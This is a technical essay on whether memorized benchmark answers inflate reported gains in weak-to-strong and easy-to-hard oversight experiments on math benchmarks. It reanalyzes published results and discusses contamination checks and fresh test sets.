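The analysis so far assumes perfect recall. If the strong model gives a memorized answer only half the time and otherwise tries to solve the problem, the effect is the same as halving $m$. In the main example, the measured PGR falls from 0.64 to 0.51. A model that starts reciting a solution but cannot recall the rest might do worse than if it had worked the problem out, which would reduce the bias further or even reverse it.

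Recall may also change during training. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on other MATH problems overwrote part of what heavily contaminated models had memorized. They point out that a lower test score after fine-tuning could therefore be a good sign, because the model may be relying less on memorized answers. A method that changes the model very little could preserve more of these answers and so have an unfair advantage over one that trains the model harder.

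The measured PGR of 0.64 also depends on the assumption that memorized problems are no easier than the others. Suppose the average scores without recall are still 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70, but the memorized 30% are easy problems on which the three models would have scored 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 without recall. Recall then adds 6 points to the student's score and 3 to the ceiling, and the measured PGR falls to 0.48. If the memorized problems are hard ones, on which the models would have scored 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, the measured PGR is 0.71. Widely copied problems may well be easier than average, but on a set like the AIME nearly every problem is hard for a weak model, so each recalled answer adds more to the score.

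*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a mix of clean examples and three copies of six benchmarks, and compared it with a version trained only on the clean examples. The contaminated version scored 40.00% on AIME 2025, while the clean version scored 21.67%, but both scored 77.50% on problems from the 2023 AMC.

In the simple model, recall adds $m(1-s)$ to a score of $s$. Solving for $m$ gives 23% on AIME 2025 and 15% or 16% on AIME 2024, Minerva Math and a set of olympiad problems. It gives zero on the AMC problems, but the score there was already high enough that a recall rate of 16% would have added less than 4 points. These are rough estimates from small tests, and they count any real improvement in skill as recall. Still, they suggest that recall fell far short of perfect after three direct copies in fine-tuning.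 With $m = 0.16$, the main example's PGR would be 0.52, and a student that learned nothing beyond its supervisor's level would get 0.28.

Finally, the model assumes that exposure to some test problems doesn't affect performance on the others. *Hubble* (2025) mostly supports this for tests of factual and commonsense knowledge. Its models began to memorize test items after a single copy, but they generally did no better on unseen items from the same tests, and on one test they did worse. In the murder-mystery experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, however, exposure to some items did improve performance on unseen ones. If exposure to GSM8K or MATH works that way, $s$ and $c$ are too high as measures of general skill, and removing every memorized problem from the test wouldn't correct them.

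## What do memorized answers imply for weak-to-strong results?

The original weak-to-strong experiments did not use GSM8K or MATH, so the evidence on memorized math answers applies to them only by analogy. Burns and colleagues turned 22 public language benchmarks, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. They also used chess puzzles from Lichess, where the model had to find the best first move. Their third task was reward modeling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot responses a person preferred, and it used OpenAI's private ChatGPT data.

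With plain training on weak labels, the largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap on the language benchmarks. On chess, they recovered almost none of it under the weakest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the supervisor was closer to them in size. On reward modeling, they usually recovered about 10%.

Recall could help explain why the public benchmarks gave better results than the private data. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers list this difference as an open question. Recall also can't explain why PGR fell on chess as the student got larger, because larger models tend to memorize more, which should push PGR up.

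### Leakage is broader than exposure

Burns and colleagues use "pretraining leakage" to mean more than exposure to test problems. Their models also learned from text in which people do the tasks well, such as questions on online forums. They think the pretraining data very likely contained simple science questions like those in SciQ, one of their benchmarks. A superhuman model will have no superhuman examples to learn from. It may instead develop its best abilities through reinforcement learning, and these may be harder to elicit than abilities that people have demonstrated in writing.

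Using new math problems removes only part of the concern about memorization. A student model has no stored answer to a new AIME problem, but it has probably read thousands of solutions to older contest problems, and the weak supervisor may only need to get it to write another solution like them. Even if the student shows real skill on the new problems, the experiment could still overstate how well weak supervision would work for a skill that nobody has demonstrated.

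The conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning bears on another of their results. Prompts containing five examples with weak labels worked poorly for small students, but matched or beat plain fine-tuning for the largest ones. The researchers reason that a prompt encourages a model to predict some useful kind of human text, while fine-tuning encourages it to output what it knows "regardless of how it knows it". If they are right, fine-tuning will also lead a model to output memorized answers, as it did with Kocyigit and Yildirim's contaminated models after training on clean problems.

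### A student that had never seen a label

To test weak supervision without leakage, Burns and colleagues ran a small experiment with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two DINO models, which had been trained on images without class labels. AlexNet labeled 40,000 photos from ImageNet, a standard image collection. The researchers used these labels to train a linear classifier on each student's internal features, leaving the student unchanged. They then tested these classifiers on 10,000 other photos.

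| Student | AlexNet's score | Student with AlexNet's labels | Student with correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The students could not have recalled any labels, and gains of 4.1 and 7.6 points on 10,000 photos are too large to be due to chance. These results are good evidence that a weak supervisor can draw out knowledge that the student has never seen stated in words.

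The experiment with AlexNet and DINO is only a partial control, because classifying a photo is very different from solving a competition problem. DINO's features probably already place similar objects close together, so the classifier mainly has to learn a name for each group, and many of AlexNet's mistakes on single photos can average out. It isn't clear that a long math solution has any counterpart to this. The experiment also doesn't measure how much leakage adds, because it has no matching student that saw labels in pretraining. Nor can it test the conjecture about prompting, because a DINO model doesn't take prompts.

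### The move to GSM8K and MATH

Yang et al. and Shi et al. applied the weak-to-strong method to GSM8K and MATH-500. Neither paper reports a check for whether the strong models had already seen the test problems.

Both teams tried to remove the supervisor's mistakes before training on its labels. Yang and colleagues had the strong model answer the training questions and kept those where it agreed with the supervisor. Shi and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question from the supervisor and kept the questions where one answer came up often enough. After training on those, the student answered the discarded questions, and the researchers added its most consistent answers to the training data.

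The last column of the table gives the share of the test that the student would need to recall to reach its best score, if it were otherwise no better than its supervisor and the supervisor recalled nothing. (The ceilings for Llama2-70b are calculated from the PGRs in the paper.)

| Supervisor → student | Test | Supervisor | Plain training | Best result | Ceiling | Recall needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
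| Gemma-2b → Llama2-70b | GSM8K | 25.2% | 29.0% | 64.5% | 72.0% | 53% |
| Gemma-2b → Llama2-70b | MATH-500 | 11.6% | 10.0% | 16.0% | 17.8% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B → 70B | GSM8K | 74.8% | 75.2% | 81.5% | 80.4% | 27% |
| Llama 3 8B → 70B | MATH-500 | 23.8% | 27.2% | 35.2% | 33.2% | 15% |
| DeepSeek 7B → 67B | GSM8K | 48.4% | 62.4% | 72.9% | 75.7% | 48% |
| DeepSeek 7B → 67B | MATH-500 | 11.4% | 16.8% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 12% |

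Recall probably doesn't explain most of Llama2-70b's gain on GSM8K. The model would have to have memorized about half the test, and it can score that well without memorized answers, since it solved more than half of the new problems in GSM1k. Because that result came from ordinary prompting, it shows that the model had the skill but doesn't show that Gemma-2b's labels elicited it.

The MATH-500 gains are much easier to explain by recall. For Llama2-70b, 25 memorized problems would account for the gain. Llama 3 70B would need about 75, which seems like a lot given how few of the problems Llama3.1-8B could complete in the partial-prompt test. But a model with 70 billion parameters has probably memorized more than one with 8 billion.

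A side experiment by Shi and colleagues provides some evidence against recall on GSM8K. They trained the student on the supervisor's final answers without the reasoning, and it scored 13.64%. Even with correct labels, it reached only 30.93%. (The table's caption says that these are DeepSeek models, but the scores with reasoning match the Llama 3 runs.) If the model had memorized a direct link from many GSM8K questions to their final answers, this training should have brought those answers out. However, GSM8K's published solutions show the working before the final answer, so a model that had memorized whole solutions might have to write out the steps to reach the answer.

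The highest PGRs in that paper also come from picking the best filter setting by its test score, which exaggerates a method's success even when the models haven't memorized any answers. For Llama 3 on MATH-500, the researchers tried 23 settings, and the student's score ranged from 22.6% to 35.2%. The best setting gave the PGR of 121%. The researchers also tested the DeepSeek models on a larger set of MATH problems, where the PGR for the setting that had reached 127% on MATH-500 fell to 107%. Using a larger set reduces sampling error but not the risk that the models saw the problems in training, since these problems are just as old.

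### Memorized answers to the training questions

Recalled answers to the training questions can also affect these experiments. The researchers withhold the correct answers, but most of the questions come from the public GSM8K and MATH training sets, which developers often openly use to train models, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

Memorized answers matter most for filters that rely on the strong model's own judgment. In the GSM8K runs by Yang and colleagues, 88% to 92% of the labels that passed the agreement filter were correct, even though the weak supervisor, Gemma-2b, could solve only a quarter of the test problems. Much of this accuracy probably reflects Llama2-70b's skill at such problems. But if Llama2-70b had memorized some of the training answers, it was in effect checking the supervisor's labels against them. It couldn't do this for a problem that nobody has solved, and testing the trained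 student on a fresh set wouldn't reveal that it had done so in training.

### Attempts to get closer to unseen problems

Yang and colleagues also ran an experiment on OlympicArena, a set of very hard problems developed after Llama 3's release. Llama 3 8B Instruct supervised Llama 3 70B on 6,020 questions without answers. On 313 test questions, the supervisor scored 11.82%, while the 70B model scored 12.46% after plain training on the supervisor's labels and 15.65% with the full method.

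This is the closest the paper comes to a fresh set, but a new dataset can contain old problems, and the researchers don't say when these were written. The student also solved only 12 more problems than its supervisor, a difference that chance could easily produce on a test of this size. Since the training questions had no solutions, there is no strong ceiling for calculating a PGR.

In preliminary tests on GSM8K and MATH, prompting brought out most of what Llama 3 70B could do, and fine-tuning added little or made performance worse. On OlympicArena, fine-tuning helped, while prompting with the supervisor's solutions gave only 8.63%, below the supervisor's own score. This difference hints that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, but it could also arise because prompting works badly on very hard problems, especially when most of the example solutions are wrong.

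Recall could also help a model that judges solutions instead of writing them. *DuaShepherd* (2025) trained reward models for math on labels made by multiplying the scores of two other models. When the reward models were used to choose among several attempts at MATH-500 problems, the 72-billion-parameter model reached 56.2% accuracy, compared with 52.6% for the best 7-billion-parameter version. The paper compares this to weak-to-strong generalization. But the larger model comes from the Qwen2.5-Math family, so it may have memorized much of MATH-500. A judge that has memorized the answer can pick the attempt that ends with it without evaluating the steps. The larger model also did better on ProcessBench, but only by 2 points. That benchmark tests whether a model can find mistakes in a solution, so a memorized final answer should help less there.

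The math task in Wen and colleagues' experiment with AI agents carries a similar risk. The student checks whether an answer is correct, and a student that remembers the correct answer only has to compare two numbers. The experiment's precautions against memorization are therefore especially important.

### How the gain develops during pretraining

Pretraining gives a model both general ability and exposure to particular problems, and weak-to-strong generalization could depend on either. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how the weak-to-strong gain changes as pretraining proceeds. They used 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, each saved at a different point in pretraining. The task was to predict which of two chatbot responses was more helpful or more harmless. They trained a linear classifier on each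 version's internal features, using labels from a model in the same family with about 1 billion parameters.

The earliest versions, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, failed to beat their supervisors. Later ones did, and the gain grew before leveling off. The gain closely followed how well a linear classifier could identify the right response from the model's features, with an $R^2$ of about 0.90 in one case. The student was itself a linear classifier on those features, which makes the correlation less surprising.

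These experiments don't directly separate ability from exposure, since a later version has more of both. Pythia, however, can't have memorized the test labels, because its developers trained it on the Pile, a text collection from 2020, and the two preference datasets come from work published in 2022. It still came to outperform its supervisor.

The paper's theory does separate the two. In it, the correct answer to an input $x$ is $f(\mathbf{v}_*^\top x)$, so it depends on a single hidden direction $\mathbf{v}_*$. Pretraining sees inputs without answers and finds the direction $\mathbf{v}$ in which they vary most. What matters is how well the two directions line up:

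$$\rho = |\mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{v}_*|.$$

A student that starts from a random direction learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. If $\rho$ is high enough, the student starts close enough to the right direction to outperform its supervisor, though the supervisor's systematic errors limit by how much. This version of pretraining contains no answers, so the student cannot be recalling them.

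Like the DINO experiment, this shows that weak-to-strong generalization doesn't require memorized answers, but the gains on MATH-500 may still have depended on them. Competition math probably doesn't reduce to one direction in a model's features, and Yao and colleagues leave mathematical reasoning to future work.

### Does a remembered answer count as latent knowledge?

One objection to this criticism is that a memorized answer is also something the strong model knows and its supervisor doesn't. Burns and colleagues describe the strong ceiling as everything the strong model knows, and they want to elicit that knowledge whatever its source. A doctor who asks a model whether two drugs are dangerous together has no reason to prefer that it work out the answer from chemistry rather than recall it from an obscure journal. Eliciting a memorized answer can also be an achievement if the supervisor's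 labels are often wrong, because training on them pushes the student toward the supervisor's mistakes.

The most useful things a superhuman model knows will often be things no human has written down. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code for people who need to know whether the code does what the user wanted. Nobody has written down the answer, so the model would have to work it out and report it honestly. Success with memorized answers is little evidence that a method could get the model to do either.

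A method that works by bringing out what people have written might even do harm where the model is more accurate than they are, because it could favor the usual human answer over the model's own. Burns and colleagues raise a similar worry, that superhuman models will imitate their supervisors. This is speculative, since none of these experiments includes a question on which the published answer is wrong and the model can detect the error.

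The reply seems stronger the more oversight is meant for unsolved problems. The objection is right about questions that the supervisor can't answer but someone else has. Even for those, GSM8K and MATH are an easy test. Their published answers are nearly all correct, so a student that repeats answers from its training data will usually be right. On the drug question, the training data may contain several conflicting claims, and the method would have to get the student to give the correct one.

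If recall counts as latent knowledge, the gains reported on GSM8K and MATH-500 are evidence of elicitation, because the strong models gave correct answers that their supervisors could not. The usual problems of small tests and selected settings still apply. Even then, the gains don't show that the same methods would recover a similar share of the gap on problems that nobody has written about.

If recall doesn't count, the DINO result is unaffected. Llama2-70b's large gain on GSM8K mostly holds too, because the model can solve similar new problems, although its PGR may be too high. DeepSeek's gain on GSM8K is also probably mostly skill, since recall could explain it only if the model had memorized nearly half the test. The MATH-500 gains are much less certain, and Yuan and colleagues' is the most doubtful because their student could complete so much of that test from memory.

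The two views also require different strong ceilings. If recall counts, the ceiling should include every memorized answer that training on correct labels can bring out. If it doesn't, researchers need to measure the supervisor, the student and the ceiling on problems that could not have been in any of the models' training data.

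## What do memorized answers imply for training on easy problems and testing on hard ones?

Researchers who run an easy-to-hard experiment withhold the solutions to the hard problems, but the model may already have learned them in pretraining, which can make training on easy problems look better than it is. The experiment is usually considered a success if a model trained only on easy problems does almost as well on hard ones as a model trained on both. Suppose that on new hard problems, the first model scores 10% and the second scores 20%. If 30% of the hard test answers were memorized in pretraining and both models reproduce them, the scores become 37% and 44%. The first model then seems nearly as good as the second, though it scores only half as high on new problems.

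### How well did the easy-trained models do on hard problems?

Sun and colleagues trained two sizes of Llemma, an open math model, on solutions to MATH problems. They used solutions from GPT-4 or ChatGPT because MATH's own skip many steps. The table shows the share of MATH-500 problems that each model solved when it always picked the most probable next token.

| Model | Author of the training solutions | Trained on levels 1–3 | Trained on all levels |
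|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma 7B | GPT-4 | 19.8% | 20.6% |
| Llemma 7B | ChatGPT | 30.0% | 31.4% |
| Llemma 34B | GPT-4 | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| Llemma 34B | ChatGPT | 32.2% | 35.4% |

Leaving out the hard problems cost at most 3.2 points. The choice of training solutions mattered more, since the easy-trained 34B model scored 7.4 points higher with ChatGPT's than with GPT-4's. (The ChatGPT collection, called MetaMath, also includes GSM8K problems, so the two sets differ in more than their author.)

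These scores cover the whole test, and almost half of it is easy. The 7B model's results by difficulty imply that 262 of the 500 problems are at levels 4 and 5. After training on only easy problems, it solved 32 of those 262 when GPT-4 had written the training solutions and 39 when ChatGPT had. After training on all levels, it solved 26 and 36. Seeing solutions to hard problems did not visibly help this model solve other hard problems, although differences of 3 to 6 problems could be due to chance. Easy training did about as well as full training partly because the model solved few hard problems after either.

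The same is true of the paper's reinforcement learning results. Sun and colleagues point out that their best 7B model scored 34.0%, beating the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all levels. Their model had scored 28.8% before reinforcement learning, so it gained 26 problems, but 23 of them were easy and only 3 were hard. That would be weak evidence of easy-to-hard generalization even if recall played no part. The researchers also chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels, so they made a little use of hard answers.

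### Which problems had Llemma already seen?

Llemma's developers built it on Code Llama, which Meta had built on Llama 2. Llama 2's pretraining data is secret, but Llemma's developers published the 55 billion tokens of math papers, web pages and code that they added. They also searched this material for test problems, counting a match when any run of 30 words from a problem or its official solution appeared in a document (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023, *Llemma*).

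A search of OpenWebMath found matches for 348 of the 5,000 MATH test problems, or about 7%. Wang and colleagues' stricter search had counted 195 occurrences. Only 34 of the official MATH solutions had a match. For GSM8K, two problems and no solutions had matches.

The developers then read 100 of the matching pages. Of these, 41 had no solution, 9 had a wrong or missing answer, 49 had a different solution with the right answer, and 1 had the official solution. Half the pages gave the correct answer, even though the search for official solutions had found very little. At that rate, at least 3% or 4% of MATH test problems appeared in the corpus with their correct answers.

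The matches were also more common among hard problems. Levels 4 and 5 account for 275 of the 370 test items that matched in either the problem or the solution. Sun and colleagues estimate that slightly over half of MATH's problems are at those levels, so about 10% of hard problems had a match, compared with about 4% of easy ones. Length may explain part of this, because a longer text has more 30-word runs that could match and a problem with fewer than 30 words has none. Still, the hard problems, which an easy-to-hard experiment treats as unsupervised, were if anything more exposed than the easy ones.

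This exposure had no visible effect on Llemma's scores. At level 5, the 34B model solved 6.1% of the 181 items with a match and 6.4% of the others, and lower levels showed no consistent pattern. If half of the level 5 matches had included the answer and the model had recalled one in five of those, it would have scored about 16% on the matched items. Azerbayev and colleagues also searched OpenWebMath for passages from the model's own solutions. They found 13 matches, all common number sequences such as the Fibonacci numbers, plus one polynomial factorization.

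The lack of recall is consistent with how few times each page was repeated in training. Web pages made up more than half of the added training data, so the 34B model was trained on each page about twice and the 7B model about seven times. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, small models trained on ten copies or fewer also scored about as badly as those trained on none.

This evidence has two gaps. First, the developers tested Llemma before Sun and colleagues trained it further, and Kocyigit and Yildirim found that later training on other problems can bring stored answers back, though scores rose by only a few points in their case. Second, the search can't show what was in Llama 2's data. An item without a match in the published corpus might still have been in that data, which would make the two groups in the comparison more alike. However, before the math training, Code Llama 34B solved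 only 12.2% of MATH, so it was not giving many memorized answers then.

Llemma can also solve some problems it hasn't memorized. Its developers tested it on 32 math questions from the May 2023 SAT, the American college entrance exam, which took place after they had collected nearly all of their data. The 34B model got 71.9% right, compared with 40.6% for Code Llama 34B. The questions are few, multiple-choice and easier than most of MATH, but the gain can't have come from memorized answers to them. Recall probably explains little of what Sun and colleagues' generators could do.

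### What GPT-4 and ChatGPT may have passed on

Information about hard problems could also have reached Llemma through the solutions that GPT-4 and ChatGPT wrote. In the easy-only runs, these solutions covered easy training problems, so they could not directly supply the answers to hard test problems. But OpenAI had included some of the MATH training set in GPT-4's pretraining data, and ChatGPT had probably been trained on a lot of competition math too. A model trained on hard problems may solve easy ones with methods that also work on hard ones, for example by setting up an equation where a beginner would try out numbers.

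The experiment is meant to represent supervisors who can't solve the hard problems, but GPT-4 and ChatGPT could solve many of them. Their supervision on easy problems may therefore have been better than a supervisor limited to easy problems could provide. This concern is separate from recall of memorized answers, and it would remain with a fresh test set.

### Could the evaluator have recognized the right answers?

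The 52.5% result came from a 34B generator that wrote 1,024 solutions to each problem and an evaluator that helped choose among them. The main evaluators, trained only on easy problems, combined the training of a process reward model (PRM) and an outcome reward model (ORM), which scores a whole solution by whether its final answer is right. The best voting method added up the scores of solutions with the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest total. The easy-trained 34B generators reached 43.4% or 46.0% with a plain majority vote over 256 solutions. The evaluator therefore seems to have added at least 6 points, though some of the gain may come from the larger number of solutions.

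In one level 5 problem from the paper, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometer and 90 seconds to travel the length of a hallway, and the solver must find the hallway's length in meters. The robot moves at 400 meters an hour, so the answer is 10. The most common answer was 36, with 139 votes to 99 for the correct one. One solution reached 36 by mixing up the units and setting 1/2.5 equal to $x$/90. But the evaluator's scores added up to 23.7 for the answer 10 and 11.3 for 36, so the correct answer won. The evaluator may have detected the unit mistake, or it may have memorized 10 as the answer to this problem.

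Sun and colleagues expect evaluators to generalize better than generators because checking a solution is easier than writing one. But recognizing an answer is also easier than recalling it, so a model that never produces a memorized answer might still give it a higher score. Schaeffer and colleagues could detect a single copy of the test set in the training data from the probabilities their models assigned to the reference solutions, long before the models could recite any of them. The Llemma analysis covered only what the model wrote, so it doesn't rule out recognition by an evaluator built on Llemma.

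A gain of 6.5 points is about 33 problems, and the majority vote got about 270 wrong. For recognition to explain the whole gain, the evaluator would have to recognize the answers to about 12% of those 270. Roughly 5% of the hard problems appeared with a correct answer in the published corpus. Recognition could explain the gain only if it was very reliable and many more of the answers appeared in Llama 2's data or in reworded problems that the search missed.

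Other results in the paper suggest that the evaluators were mostly judging the reasoning. The researchers tested 7B evaluators on balanced sets, where guessing would be right half the time. The PRM correctly judged 80.4% of individual steps, but correctly judged the final answer for only 63.5% of whole solutions. An evaluator that relied on memorized answers should do better on whole solutions, since most steps don't contain the final answer. The ORM's judgments also agreed more with the PRM's than with the final-answer labels used to train the ORM.

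The combined evaluator did better on whole solutions, at 74.4%. It could reach that score by recognizing the answers to about half of the solutions and guessing on the rest, so the score alone doesn't rule out a large role for memorization. A test on new hard problems would have been more informative, but Sun and colleagues report results only on public benchmarks.

### An oversight comparison with fresh exams

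Lightman and colleagues tested their evaluators on new problems. They didn't separate easy training from hard testing, but they studied a closely related question: whether a PRM or an ORM is better at picking correct solutions. On MATH-500, a PRM built on GPT-4 picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems when choosing among 1,860 solutions to each. It was well ahead of the ORM, which was slightly ahead of a majority vote.

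The researchers then repeated the comparison, with 100 solutions per question, on exams released after OpenAI compiled the pretraining data. They used Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students can take for college credit, and two AMC contests.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
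| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

(The paper's text gives the total as 224, but the rows add up to 234, and the overall scores for the PRM and the majority vote fit that number.)

The PRM came first on every exam, so its advantage doesn't depend on recall of the test questions. The AMC result is especially relevant to easy-to-hard experiments because its questions are the most like MATH. Both reward models beat the majority vote on the AMC by at least 16 points, which is good evidence that an evaluator can find correct solutions to new competition problems. But these evaluators were trained on problems of every difficulty and built on a much stronger base model than Llemma, so the result doesn't show that training on easy problems alone would be enough.

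The evidence that the PRM beats the ORM on new competition problems is weaker. The PRM's lead on the AMC questions is only 3 or 4 problems, and most of its overall lead comes from the AP exams. The ORM did worse than the majority vote on all three AP exams, though it had been slightly ahead on MATH-500. Chemistry and physics are very different from the math that the evaluators trained on, so the ORM's drop may have more to do with the subject than with whether the questions were new.

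The problems also may not all have been fresh. The researchers had trained GPT-4 further on MathMix, 1.5 billion tokens of math text, much of which was not in the original pretraining data. They don't say when they collected it. They tried to remove MATH test problems from MathMix by matching text, but acknowledge that reworded versions could have got through.

Apart from the fresh exams, Lightman and colleagues give three reasons to think that contamination did not affect their conclusions.

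Their first piece of evidence is that they read many of the model's solutions and saw no clear signs of memorization. This evidence is weak, as they partly admit, because a memorized solution can look just like a well-reasoned one.

They also argue that contamination would affect all the methods about equally. This is convincing for the generator, since the PRM, the ORM and the majority vote all choose from the same kind of solutions. It's less convincing for the evaluators, because a reward model might recognize a memorized answer, which could exaggerate its advantage over a majority vote. Memorization seems less likely to explain the PRM's lead over the ORM. The ORM was trained to predict whether the final answer is right, which probably encouraged it to use memorized answers at least as much as the PRM's training did.

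The third argument is that the PRM often found correct solutions to problems that the generator almost never solved. One problem was to find the value of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which is −√3. Only 0.1% of the generator's attempts were correct, or about 2 in 1,860, and the PRM ranked a correct one first. If GPT-4 had memorized that answer, the generator would probably have given it more often. The PRM started from the same model, so it probably hadn't memorized the answer either. This is the best of the three arguments, but it applies only to problems with low success rates, because a problem that the generator nearly always solves could be either easy or memorized.

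Some of the PRM's mistakes also suggest that it wasn't relying on memorized answers. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, two of the six balls in Bob's bag are the color she moved, so the answer is 1/3. The PRM accepted a solution that counted only one of them and answered 1/6. If it had been checking the final answer against a memorized one, it should have rejected that solution.

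### The 500 problems left for testing

The PRM's training data, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels for individual steps in solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. Lightman and colleagues worried about overfitting to the 7,500 training problems, so they added 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems and left the other 500 as a test set, now called MATH-500. PRM800K therefore includes worked and labeled solutions to 90% of the original test set, so only MATH-500 is a fair test for a model trained on it.

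The researchers picked the MATH-500 problems at random, which keeps them representative of the whole test set but doesn't separate them from similar problems. If a MATH-500 problem has a near copy elsewhere in the original test set, there is a 90% chance that the copy is in PRM800K. In easy-to-hard experiments, the effect depends on the copy's difficulty. Sun and colleagues removed the level 4 and 5 problems from their easy training set, so a near copy could help with a hard test problem only if the copy was rated level 3 or below.

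### Easy training data on other benchmarks

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, report a more striking effect. Their main experiments trained nothing and simply put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt of Llama-2-70b, a general-purpose model. They compared easy examples with hard ones on GSM8K and on three sets of science and trivia questions. For GSM8K, easy problems took 2 or 3 steps and hard ones took 6 to 11. Their measure of success is the supervision gap recovered, or SGR:

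$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{score with easy examples} - \text{score with no examples}}{\text{score with hard examples} - \text{score with no examples}},$$

where all three scores are on hard test questions. The SGR was between 70% and 100% on every dataset. For GSM8K it was 79%, but there were only 333 hard test problems and the 95% interval runs from 19% to 139%. The estimates for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no trivia questions, and for college-level science questions are also very uncertain. Only those for grade-school science are reasonably precise.

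SGR is less sensitive to recall than PGR in one respect. Its baseline is the strong model rather than a weaker supervisor, so memorized answers can raise the baseline too. Suppose that on new problems the model scores 5% with no examples in its prompt, 20% with easy ones and 40% with hard ones, which gives an SGR of 43%. If it has memorized 20% of the test answers and gives them under all three prompts, the SGR stays at 43%. But if it gives them only when the prompt includes examples, the SGR rises to 66%.

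On GSM8K, it seems the no-example baseline would fail to show memorized answers. Across problems of all difficulties, Llama-2-70b scored 4.8% with no examples and 56.2% with eight, so it could solve many more problems than the baseline showed, whether by skill or by recall.

Exposure is also a bigger risk here than in most GSM8K experiments. Hase and colleagues list 8,792 GSM8K problems, exactly the size of the training and test sets combined. Most of their test questions therefore probably came from the official training set, which developers are allowed to train on. But Llama2-70B also solved more than half of the new problems in GSM1k, so recall can't explain most of its 56.2% score. Recall could still matter more on the hard problems, where scores were lower.

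Hase and colleagues did not test for leakage. Their closest control tested whether examples only teach the answer format. They replaced the examples with trivially simple questions in the same format, and found that scores on hard questions still depended on which examples the model saw. This suggests that the examples do more than teach the format, but it doesn't distinguish skill from recall, since some prompts may bring out memorized answers better than others. They also didn't run the control on GSM8K. In another comparison, they noticed that Qwen-72B appeared to have been trained on StrategyQA.

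They write that they can't be certain the models weren't repeating memorized answers to hard questions, and they recommend test sets that are private or collected after pretraining. Neither their experiments nor Sun and colleagues' used such a set, and the 2026 comparison in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* also relied on MATH, so it is still unclear whether these easy-to-hard gains would hold on new math problems.

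Hase and colleagues mention less encouraging evidence from a 2023 study by Dziri and colleagues, which found that GPT-3.5 could struggle with simple mathematical problems that needed more steps than those in its fine-tuning data, even when it wrote out its reasoning. One of the tasks was multiplying numbers with several digits, where a model can't have memorized most of the answers. Hase and colleagues reply that this doesn't contradict their results, because SGR compares easy supervision with hard supervision and can be high even when the model solves few hard problems. This is fair, but it also means that a high SGR doesn't guarantee that easy supervision will produce a model that can do the hard task.

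## How can an experiment separate recall from skill?

Researchers can test a model on problems it can't have seen, or keep the old benchmark and work out which answers the model recalls. New problems give more convincing results, but good ones are scarce, so most experiments will probably need both approaches.

### Fresh and generated problems

If a contest was held after every model in the experiment was released, the models can't have memorized its answers, except for the few problems that have older versions online. The main drawback is low precision, because each contest has few problems. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, took 112 problems from four 2025 contests to study proofs written by language models. On a test of that size, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points in either direction, so the 11-point gain in the Qwen experiment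 would be barely distinguishable from chance.

Methods that use the strong model to filter the supervisor's labels also need fresh training questions, because the model may recall the answers to public ones. These methods may need thousands of questions, and only a program can generate that many cheaply.

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that generates problems by changing the rules of arithmetic. It takes a calculation from a GSM8K solution, such as 15 + 4 = 19, and applies one of nine kinds of change. The answer might become 60 because the plus sign now means multiplication, or 24 because every result goes up by 5. The model has to infer the rule from examples or follow a written description of it. A random seed determines the calculation and the details of the rule, so the same seed reproduces a test and a new seed creates a different one. When models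 had to infer the rule, their scores varied little across five seeds, with standard deviations below 3 points.

Knowing the ordinary answer helps on only about a fifth of these problems, where the new rule happens to leave the answer unchanged. For example, if the rule is to take the remainder after dividing by 50, 19 is still 19. Researchers can drop the problems whose answers don't change.

A low score on this test can reflect habit instead of a lack of skill. With 64 examples of the new rule, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 34.7%, while the version with extra math training scored 20.4%, about the score that ordinary arithmetic would give. The math version can surely handle one-line sums, so it probably kept applying the usual rules. The test may therefore understate the skill of math-trained models, which oversight experiments often use.

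MatheMagic also covers a narrow range of skills. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to infer some rules did not meaningfully improve its performance on most others, so a successful oversight method might not work on rules outside its training set. Success on one-line arithmetic would be weak evidence of success on competition math.

### Searching the training data, or planting problems in it

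If a developer has published a model's training data, researchers can search that data for every test problem and compare scores on exposed and unexposed problems, as Llemma's developers did. This identifies exposure without relying on the model's behavior. The search has to cover every stage of training, including the data for reinforcement learning, and a text search will still miss soft contamination. Models with open data also tend to be weaker than the best models, so they may lack the latent skill the experiment is supposed to draw out.

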